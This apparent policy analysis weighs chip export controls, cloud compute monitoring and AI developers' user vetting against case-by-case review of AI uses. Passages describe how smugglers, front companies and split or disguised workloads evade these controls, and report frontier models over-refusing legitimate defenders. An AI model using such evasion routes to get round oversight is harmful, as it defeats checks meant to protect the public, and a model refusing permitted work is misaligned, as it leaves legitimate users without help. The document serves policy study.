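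Regulation has a different weakness in the model. The authority doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard for all of them, at best the one that suits the average company. The safer companies then spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones too little. Regulation still does better than liability if lawsuits are unlikely, companies have few assets, or all companies pose similar risks.

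Using both a standard and liability is often best, because the more dangerous companies, worried about lawsuits, do more than the standard requires. The authority can therefore set a lower standard, which saves the safer companies some expense, and rely on liability to take up what Shavell calls the "slack". But if liability is too weak to push any company above the standard, adding it has no effect. If victims always sued and companies could always pay, the standard would be unnecessary.

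Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without considering bankruptcy. They look at negligence, under which a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. The company has to choose its level of care without knowing how much the court will require. An earlier version by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) separates two benefits of taking a little more care: accidents become less costly, and the company becomes less likely to have to pay for them. If the company knows roughly how much care the court will require, the second benefit is large, because a small extra effort will probably be enough to meet the requirement, and so the company takes too much care. If it has very little idea, extra effort hardly changes its chances in court, and it takes too little.

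A minimum safety standard raises the level of care, which helps when companies are careless but does harm when they are already overcautious. Where it helps, the authority should generally set the standard below the level of care it wants, since fear of the courts will lead companies to make up the difference. The argument assumes that the authority sets and enforces the standard without error, and it ignores administrative costs. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the argument also requires another, mild premise.

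### What carries over to review and perimeter controls

Perimeter controls and case-by-case review both act before any harm occurs, so some of this theory doesn't apply to them. A company that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows about its own risks without an official having to ask, but neither a chip limit nor a review creates that incentive by itself. Shavell (2012) shows that liability is also cheaper to enforce than regulation, because a court examines a company's behaviour only if harm has occurred, while regulators usually check compliance whether or not it has. Review and perimeter controls both carry the cost of those routine checks.

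Perimeter controls do share the weakness of a uniform standard. They apply the same threshold to every customer, so they will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Case-by-case review takes effort to gather the information about each case that a uniform threshold leaves out. A perimeter control should therefore work best where the cases it covers are similar. Attempts to train a very large model for attacks are probably more alike than the thousands of things a company might do with a rented model.

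The point about slack also applies in reverse. The perimeter can be fairly loose while reviewers are checking deployments. If the government dismisses them, it has to tighten the perimeter for everyone, including the many customers who would never have done harm. Even where p′ is high enough, tightening it may lead to many refused licences and closed accounts.

Liability would still apply after a government dropped review, and it might prevent some of the harm that review would have prevented. The employer in class B is easy to find and can probably pay damages. But rejected applicants seldom learn why a company turned them down, so few will sue, and q is low. It is also low for a bank customer who loses a modest sum. For a group that plans cyber attacks from abroad, q is close to zero, so the law has to rely on stopping the group beforehand.

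### How auditors decide

Payment-card auditors regularly have to decide whether one safeguard can stand in for another. Organisations that handle card data follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS. An organisation that can't meet a requirement as written may propose a "compensating control". The organisation needs a legitimate, documented technical or business reason, and pleasing customers does not count, according to *All About INFI*, a presentation by two of the council's staff, O'Connor and Bloomfield.

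The replacement must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement and give a similar level of defence. It must go beyond what the standard already demands for the same item, address the extra risk of not meeting the requirement, and work both now and in the future. It cannot make up for a task missed in the past, such as one due two quarters ago. An assessor checks all this again every year, because a control that works in one company's network may not work in another's.

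The standard requires companies to encrypt administrators' passwords sent over a network so that eavesdroppers can't read them. In an example from the standard, a company that doesn't encrypt them cannot compensate by requiring longer passwords or locking out users after several wrong guesses. Those measures protect against guessing, not eavesdropping, and the standard already requires them, so they add nothing new. By contrast, a company waiting for a software maker to fix a flaw may be able to compensate by isolating the affected machine, limiting which devices can reach it, and monitoring all traffic to it.

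Stricter identity checks on a bank would fail this test as a replacement for reviewing its disputes system, for the same reason that longer passwords fail. They guard against impostors, but the danger is that a genuine bank will refuse valid claims. Existing chip rules wouldn't count either, because they are already part of p in the model, and only the rise from p to p′ can compensate for the loss of another safeguard.

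A government that dropped review to save money would be more like a company that chooses another way to meet a requirement's objective than one that cannot comply. PCI DSS has a separate "customized approach" for organisations that make that choice. They have to analyse the risk, test each control to prove that it works, and keep monitoring it, and an assessor then tests it too. *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* (PCI Security Standards Council, June 2026) says this approach suits organisations with robust risk management, and repeats that an assessor who helped to design a control may not assess it. So even in this field, somebody has to examine the replacement case by case.

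### Four conditions

For AI, whether a control meets the auditors' test of a similar level of defence depends on four conditions. The harm must pass the boundary where the control operates, be visible there, be hard to reroute, and be stoppable in time. A perimeter control has to do well on all four, because harm that fails any one of them gets through. Suppose 95% of class A harm passes the boundary, the check detects 95% of that, 95% of what it detects has no other route, and the refusal comes early enough for 95% of what is left. The perimeter then stops about 81% of class A harm, just above the 80% needed to replace review.

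Controls on computing power and model access can prevent a harm only if the people who could cause it need something those controls govern. A group that wants to train a very large model needs thousands of chips or somebody else's data centre. An employer that runs a small model on its own computers may not need new chips or an account with a model provider.

Whoever controls access to computing power or models can catch a harmful use only if it looks different from ordinary business. A cloud company may notice an unusually large training run by a customer it can't identify. But the screening tool's traffic looks like that of any other office software, and a rule strict enough to block the tool would also block thousands of harmless programs.

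Whether people can get around a control depends on what alternatives are available and how much work and money they take. Closing an account does little if an open-weight model would do the job equally well, but much more if the only substitute requires a year's work and a data centre. The alternatives can change quickly, so a control that works when a government drops case-by-case review may fail a few months later.

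A safeguard can stop harm only if it acts while a refusal still makes a difference. A licensing officer can stop a shipment of chips before it leaves. A cloud company that becomes suspicious halfway through a training run can still shut the run down. But if the company finds out from a quarterly report, after the customer has copied the finished model to the customer's own servers, closing the account will not get the model back.

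## What can controls on chips and cloud computing see and stop?

Hostile large-scale training is the harm most likely to involve buying or renting chips, because it needs thousands of them for weeks or months. Whether officials can notice and stop it in time depends on what they watch: chip sales, where the chips go afterwards, or who rents their computing power.

### What an export licence covers

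When a company applies to export chips, officials learn who the buyer is, where the chips are going, what type they are and how many. They can also attach conditions, as the January 2026 rule for China does. But they decide once, before the shipment, based mostly on what the exporter and buyer tell them.

Officials can know who a buyer is and still disagree about whether to trust it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. If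 Alibaba's 75,000 chips were all H200s, they would have about 100 times the computing power that a foreign data centre can now rent to Chinese companies before its chip suppliers need a licence.

Export licensing can't screen sales by smugglers, who don't apply for licences. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth* cites the newspaper's estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, while the United States was tightening its controls. Nvidia said there was no evidence of diversion. Sellers were asking about $489,000 for a ready-to-use rack of chips, roughly 50% more than similar products cost in the United States. If the report is right, the controls made the chips more expensive, but well-funded buyers could still get them.

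Courts have confirmed some of this smuggling. TweakTown's *US authorities catch 'trafficking network' smuggling $160M of NVIDIA AI chips* reports convictions in a Houston case involving $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The smugglers falsified export papers, and the Justice Department says the network relabelled chips "SANDKYAN" to disguise them. A bank transfer from China, rather than the export paperwork, gave investigators their lead. The government says it has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

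### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a data centre company in Singapore and was a major customer of Nvidia. The US government has been investigating it since 2024 and has not said publicly where all the company's chips went.

MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises what the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed in a joint statement posted on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 US agents and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed Alice Huang, who then ran the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. According to Business Today, the statement announces no charges against the company or Huang. On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast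 Asian companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them controlled US goods.

Much of the rest is allegation. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarizes a 2025 New York Times investigation that traced Megaspeed to an offshore unit set up in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. Megaspeed bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips and allegedly either let Chinese companies use them or re-exported them to China. According to a later Times report, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia's "no sell" decision. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission, and Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. The press has paid most attention to claims that Alice Huang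 worked for Chinese intelligence, because of her reported relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not a relative. MeriTalk cites a CNN report that US officials disagree about the evidence. China rejects the claim, which has no bearing on where the chips are.

Megaspeed allegedly re-exported chips to China and let Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia over the internet. These two activities would call for different controls. An inspector who counted the chips in Megaspeed's data centres could find that some were missing if they had been re-exported, but rented chips would all still be there.

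The case also moved slowly. Seventeen months passed between the site inspection and the Entity List decision, long enough for a company to train several models, and the Entity List can only affect Megaspeed's future purchases. Lau and colleagues report that the Times also alleged that Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted its agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

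### Can a chip show where it is?

One proposed remedy is to verify chips' location after delivery. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes how this could work. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which only that chip can produce because it requires a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away by fibre. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't speed the reply up to make it seem nearer.

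Timing a chip's replies can locate it accurately enough for some important cases. A chip in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru could respond to a server in neighbouring Singapore within a few milliseconds. If somebody moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. A smuggler might unplug the chip instead, but officials would at least know which chip had stopped responding and who had bought it. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine in Singapore could then respond in its place.

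Some of the necessary technology exists. Nvidia's H100 can use a built-in key to sign a report on its configuration. Nvidia designed this to reassure customers who rent chips in other people's data centres. It is harder to guard against an owner who wants to deceive the government and can keep the chip in a laboratory for months. Researchers have also proposed other controls, which are mostly still designs. These include chips that stop working unless the owner regularly obtains a new digital licence, and chips that can connect to no more than a fixed number of others.

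Even if these mechanisms worked perfectly, they would show only where a chip is, whether its owner has permission to run it, and perhaps how much work it has done. The chip performs the same kind of arithmetic whether a model is writing a poem or refusing a refund, and today's chips have no way to distinguish the two.

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that such mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that it will require specialist AI cloud companies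 outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. This makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible among cooperative customers, but it is much weaker evidence that tracking would work on smugglers, who have a strong incentive not to install the software.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act (which covers chipmaking equipment) to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that this was the last approval needed. Congress had not yet passed the package in early December, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

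As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act required Commerce to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences, giving Congress time to block a licence by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). This would have added a case-by-case decision by Congress to the one Commerce already makes. The later version bans sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. The later version also covers Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres, under provisions that the White House added, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

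In the Townhall article, a former congressman argues that controls like these will drive customers away. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building and advertising satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. These figures count chips, not processing power, and Huawei might have grown anyway, since the Chinese government wants companies to buy domestic chips. But his concern is valid, because if buyers switch to chips that the United States doesn't control, officials can no longer monitor those buyers or refuse them.

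### What a cloud provider knows

A company that rents out chips can oversee their use for longer than one that sells them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a provider can limit how much compute each customer gets and suspend access at any time. A seller can do neither after delivering the chips.

Heim and colleagues divide what a provider could do for regulators into four roles. As a securer, it protects a developer's model weights and data from theft. As a record keeper, it records who its customers are and how much compute they use, and passes some of this information to the government. As a verifier, it checks whether customers are doing what they claim, such as whether a training run stayed below its declared size. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off customers who break the rules. Providers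 already do much of the securing and record keeping for their own purposes. Verification is harder, and enforcement requires someone to decide first that a rule was broken.

Egan and Heim's scheme concentrates on record-keeping and reporting. The government would set a compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers and adjust it as technology changed. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report those who seemed to pose a high risk. A government office would design and run the scheme with the industry, and the United States would press other countries to adopt similar rules, since customers could otherwise avoid the rules by renting elsewhere. Egan and Heim say the scheme won't address every risk from AI.

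The Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. US cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyber attacks. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, before Commerce had finished the rule.

A provider routinely knows a customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, as well as which chips the customer rented and for how long. From these records it can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 1,000 of them running for 30 days cannot exceed 2.6×10^24 operations. The true figure is usually less than half of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The calculation covers only one customer at one provider, so a customer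 who splits a project among four providers under four company names will look like four smaller customers unless the providers share records.

Heim and colleagues think providers can probably also tell training from inference. Training a large model usually keeps many closely connected chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with heavy traffic between them and regular pauses to save the model. Inference for the public uses smaller groups of chips that hardly need to communicate with each other, and the load rises and falls with the time of day. A provider can observe these patterns without reading the customer's data.

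The distinction between training and inference has become less sharp, though. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model makes many attempts at a task and then learns from the results. Making the attempts is inference, even though it is part of a training run. Overnight batch jobs, such as summarising millions of documents, are inference but can run as steadily as training. A customer could also run pointless calculations to disguise its usage pattern, though this would waste expensive chip time. A provider's classification would therefore be good enough to decide which customers to ask about, but weak evidence when a customer is trying to deceive the provider.

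A cloud provider can know that a workload is inference without knowing its purpose. Billing records don't show what users ask, what the model answers or how well its safeguards work. Some customers encrypt their data even while the chips are processing it, so that the provider can't read it.

### Privacy objections

Many customers would object to a cloud company reporting on them. The large US providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop their own AI models, so a customer that had to explain its training runs to its provider might be informing a competitor. Companies and researchers may also fear that a government will use records collected for security to watch political opponents or favour some businesses.

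Supporters of compute monitoring in the United States can cite *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, gives bank customers no right to privacy in the records their bank keeps about them. A cloud company's billing records look similar. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court refused to extend this reasoning to detailed records of a phone's location, and a minute-by-minute log of a company's computing might be more like those than like bank records.

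Cloud companies have rights too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The federal Stored Communications Act also restricts what some providers may tell the government about their customers without legal process, so Congress might have to write an exception for routine reports. Some developers would also argue that the First Amendment protects training and publishing a model as speech.

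These objections have reasonable answers. The government could ask only for customers' identities and how much compute they use, set the threshold high enough to affect few customers, and require a court order for anything more. The hotels' objections would no longer apply if providers could challenge a demand before complying. A rule about the amount of computing is easier to defend as a limit on conduct than a rule about what a model may say. The US proposals also mostly concern foreign companies abroad, which have little protection under the US Constitution.

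But each of these replies depends on keeping the monitoring limited. A provider that collects only names and chip-hours intrudes very little, but it can't tell whether a system is safe. If it read prompts or tested its customers' models to find out, the privacy objections would become much stronger, and the provider would in effect be doing case-by-case review without a regulator's training or accountability.

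### The November 2026 rule

The US rule on remote access requires the shallow kind of information, mainly who owns the customers and how much computing power they get. Before November, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, in a letter to the commerce secretary, cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on chips rented abroad.

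The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule. Its announcement, BIS (2026), describes the text as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale interprets this wording as a sign that the agencies were split over whether to issue the rule.

The limit of 12,000,000 units of total processing performance applies to the combined computing power a data centre provides to all companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre in Norway that rents 500 H100s to a start-up with a Chinese parent and 300 to a Chinese retailer exceeds the limit, although neither rental does so alone. The owner can't avoid this by splitting the chips between two buildings, because BIS adds up the totals for "linked data centers", and a digital connection is enough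 to link them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that pool their resources, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one.

The chip seller must collect information on how the data centre buying the chips screens its own customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller is presumed under the rule to know of a prohibited use and must resolve the doubt before shipping. This is a sensible way to deal with front companies, although good forgeries could still fool both the data centre and the seller.

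The rule also applies after delivery. According to the National Law Review (2026), a data centre needs authorisation if it later starts using its chips to provide restricted access above the limit, and sellers must warn buyers of this. The operator is responsible even if it took no part in importing the chips. This deals with a weakness of ordinary export licences, which officials grant based on the buyer's plans at the time.

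Data centres that were already providing this much access have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule has no provision for those that apply in time and get no answer. The rule may affect a Malaysian data centre known as A201. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* relays a report that A201 will open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers and supply a large Chinese technology company. Four or five racks of Nvidia's recent chips are enough to exceed the limit.

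The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the parties, product, quantity, processing performance and destination. Those reports should make diversion easier to spot, but they contain nothing about the models the chips train or run.

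Only a few parts of the rule depend on what an AI system does. One is an exception for data centres that provide computing power solely for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop. To use the exception, the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. A recommender and a chatbot can run on the same chips, so BIS will have to trust the exporter's report or inspect the system. The rule also requires a licence when a customer uses remote access to train or supply models for companies from restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data centre therefore has to ask an unrestricted customer who its own customers are, but not whether its models are safe.

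BIS will decide licence applications case by case. The Legal 500 takes this to mean BIS is open to granting them, but notes that the rule doesn't state which factors BIS will consider for data centres. For the five countries, BIS will consider US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. None of these factors is about the safety of an AI system.

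Controls on chips and cloud computing therefore do not eliminate individual review. Officials will still judge applications one at a time while businesses wait. They will examine customers and countries, and a licensed customer can then run any model it likes.

### Gaps in the law

The National Law Review points out that the rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so by its terms it does not apply to chips in data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company could still rent those chips unless another restriction applied. The January 2024 proposal would at least have required the provider to verify such a customer's identity.

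The legal basis of the rule is also uncertain. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It now says that an October 2023 rule already prohibited some of these arrangements, in particular where a company from a restricted country uses more than half of a data centre's compute, and it invites companies that broke that rule to come forward. But according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*, BIS wrote in 2023 that it was worried about China renting computing power and was still considering how to respond, which seems inconsistent with having just banned some of these arrangements. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it assumed it needed one.

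That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House but has not become law. It would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled equipment when the department decides that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The November rule regulates access indirectly, by treating a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a kind of hardware transfer. The bill would still be a rule about who gets access, but it would regulate access directly, so it would be easier to defend in court and could probably cover chips that never left the United States.

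Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, relies on voluntary reporting, which would be cheaper and raise fewer constitutional problems. But a provider that reports a suspicious customer may lose that customer to one that doesn't, and hostile groups would soon learn which providers report.

### What 758 chips can do

Export rules measure compute differently from laws on AI models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and the threshold of 10^26 in California's and New York's laws on frontier models, apply to the total number of operations used to train a model. Export rules use total processing performance, which measures how fast chips can work, regardless of how long they run. Comparing the two requires assumptions about how long the chips run and how much of their capacity is used.

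The National Law Review puts an H100 at 15,832 units, so a data centre exceeds 12,000,000 units with 758 of them. At 16-bit precision, each chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second. Suppose a training run uses 40% of this capacity, which is a reasonable figure for a well-run project, and lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is

758 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

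This is less than a quarter of the EU threshold and about a fortieth of the American one.

| Training compute (operations) | Time needed with 758 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3×10^24 | 90 days | 758 |
| 10^25 (EU) | about 13 months | about 3,250 |
| 10^26 (California, New York) | about 10.6 years | about 32,500 |

Training at 8-bit precision, as some developers do, would roughly halve the training times and the numbers of chips for the two legal thresholds. Even so, a restricted company that stayed just below the limit at one data centre could not train a model above 10^26 operations in any useful time. It could rent from several data centres, but training one large model across them would require connecting them closely, and BIS might then count them as linked.

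The limit is therefore strict for the largest training runs, but it doesn't stop all useful training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At that rate, 758 chips would complete the same training in about five months. V3 was one of the best open-weight models of its day, and developers have since found ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute. A threshold based on the number of operations would also have missed V3, which took about 3×10^24 operations to train by the usual estimate.

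The same chips look much more powerful when used for inference. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that its public service had generated 168 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, in one day, using an average of about 227 servers with eight H800 chips each. At that rate, 758 chips would generate about 70 billion tokens a day, or some 50 billion English words. If an AI system wrote 50,000 tokens of reasoning about each of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's roughly 15,000 disputed payments a day, the chips could serve more than 90 banks of that size. A larger model would generate fewer tokens and newer chips would generate more, but a service with millions of users could clearly run on fewer chips than the limit.

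Such a service is also easier to split up than a training run. A company can put copies of its model in ten data centres that never exchange data, each with fewer than 758 chips, and it isn't clear that BIS would treat them as linked. A company with no ties to a restricted country doesn't need a licence under the remote-access limit, whatever the size of its service. In both cases the data centre's operator deals only with the company that runs the service, not with the people who send requests to it.

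## Can vetting a model's users replace reviewing its uses?

The company that runs a model deals with its users, or at least with whoever opened the account. It can check who they are, decide which requests to answer, keep a record and close the account. Access gating is therefore the perimeter control closest to the use of AI.

### How a developer gates a model

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that only vetted users can get it. By late November, version 5.2 had succeeded both under the same arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

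The process starts with an identity check. An individual who applies to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* shows a passport or another government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe the security work they do. OpenAI also requires individuals in its programme to register a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to use the account.

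Anthropic then places the applicant in one of three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds running authorised break-in tests and writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. An organisation can give Red Team Access to at most 75 people and Specialized Access to at most 25. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and attacks that cause physical damage.

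The tier determines how the filters treat a request. When Fable 5 came out in June, its classifiers passed requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in software, but an Opus model still answers requests for exploits. Developers can also tighten the filters for particular users. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

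The developer keeps monitoring use after giving a customer access. Anthropic by default stores everything that passes through its Mythos models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests that look harmless one by one. Some business customers disliked this, and Anthropic is introducing a system that leaves the data in storage the customer controls. Automated monitoring continues, but by default the customer does any human review. Review by the customer should work if a rogue employee or a thief is using the account, but much less well if the customer's own management is misusing the model.

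Finally, the developer can suspend the account. OpenAI reserves the right to do so at its sole discretion and without a refund. Its terms also make business customers liable for other people's losses if anyone uses a customer's credentials to break the rules. This gives a company with assets to lose a reason to guard its accounts, but it gives a foreign intelligence service no such reason.

### Who chooses the trusted users

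When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government, companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme and others who protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them.

OpenAI said it would next widen access through Daybreak Blue, the lower of the two tiers in its programme for defenders. Three months later, at the end of November, Astra still gave Blue users its standard refusals unless their organisation had approval for the higher tier, Daybreak Red.

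OpenAI chooses who gets into either tier. It began the programme in February with an automated identity check and later added tiers for people who could show that they defend networks, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. OpenAI now weighs identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. An applicant would struggle to predict OpenAI's decision from these criteria.

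Anthropic publishes much more detail. A firm that tests other companies' security can apply for Red Team Access with one of several proofs, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, which also helps choose early users under the June executive order.

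Published criteria help honest applicants prepare, but a front company can also use them to learn what it has to forge. Anthropic limits the danger by asking for evidence it can check elsewhere, such as an entry in a public register, and usually won't accept a screenshot. A well-funded group could still set up a company, wait a year and hire two qualified testers.

Anthropic also explains why it might refuse an organisation. It considers whether somebody could divert the model's abilities or a government could compel access to them, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Judging each applicant takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has been causing delays, and it sets no target for Specialized Access. Vetting for this top tier may be no quicker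 than the 30-day government review that developers can volunteer for.

### Who gets shut out

One objection to gating access is that it hurts defenders. Attackers can use stolen accounts or open-weight models, while a small hospital's only IT specialist has to prove she qualifies for access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates on frontier models. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may block legitimate tasks, including some that don't appear to involve cybersecurity.

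Access also depends on a user's location. Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing, its early programme for defenders, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. After the US government imposed and then lifted export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations. Mythos 5.1 was also available only to US organisations at launch. OpenAI's programme excludes some regions too. Yet a hospital in Portugal may run the same software as one in Ohio, and criminals can attack either.

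The developers have some good replies. Much everyday security work, such as checking code and fixing known flaws, doesn't require special access. Anthropic says its cyber filters will interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often with Fable 5.1 than with the original Fable 5. Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access, and a firm that wants Red Team Access can use the lower tier while it waits. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with access to Daybreak and technical help. It also plans to extend its support for defenders to partner countries. If developers stopped vetting users, attackers would get the same functions as the hospital.

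None of these replies helps an applicant whom a developer has wrongly refused. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher writes that Anthropic verified them instantly but OpenAI refused them even though the identity check had succeeded. The researcher adds that support could not escalate the case. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason, but the researcher had no way to find out. Courts in many countries would expect a public licensing authority to give reasons and allow an appeal.

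The developers also compete with some of the companies they vet. Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, runs on Mythos, and an outside firm needs Anthropic's approval to sell a similar product built on Mythos. There is no evidence that Anthropic has refused anyone for commercial reasons, but a government that relied on gating instead of its own review would leave these decisions to a company with a commercial interest in them.

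### Screening ten million accounts

Most users never apply for a special tier, so developers also screen ordinary accounts for signs of abuse. Suppose that a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people planning serious harm. An automated check catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

The check flags 950 malicious accounts and 99,990 honest ones, which are 1% of the 9,999,000 honest accounts. Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts are malicious, and the check misses another 50 malicious accounts. If the developer closed every flagged account, it would lose about 105 honest customers for each malicious one. If staff instead spent 15 minutes reviewing each flag, they would need about 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 people working for a year.

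The developer could run a second, equally accurate check on the flagged accounts and act only on those that fail both. This would clear 99% of the honest customers, but it would also clear about 48 of the 950 malicious accounts, nearly doubling the number that get through. If both checks relied on the same identity documents, the second would clear far fewer of the honest customers.

Screening works much better on people who apply for a restricted tier. Suppose 100 of 20,000 applicants are malicious and the check is no more accurate than before.

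| Accounts checked | Malicious accounts caught | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Malicious accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million, one check | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 50 |
| All 10 million, two checks | about 902 | about 1,000 | 47% | about 98 |
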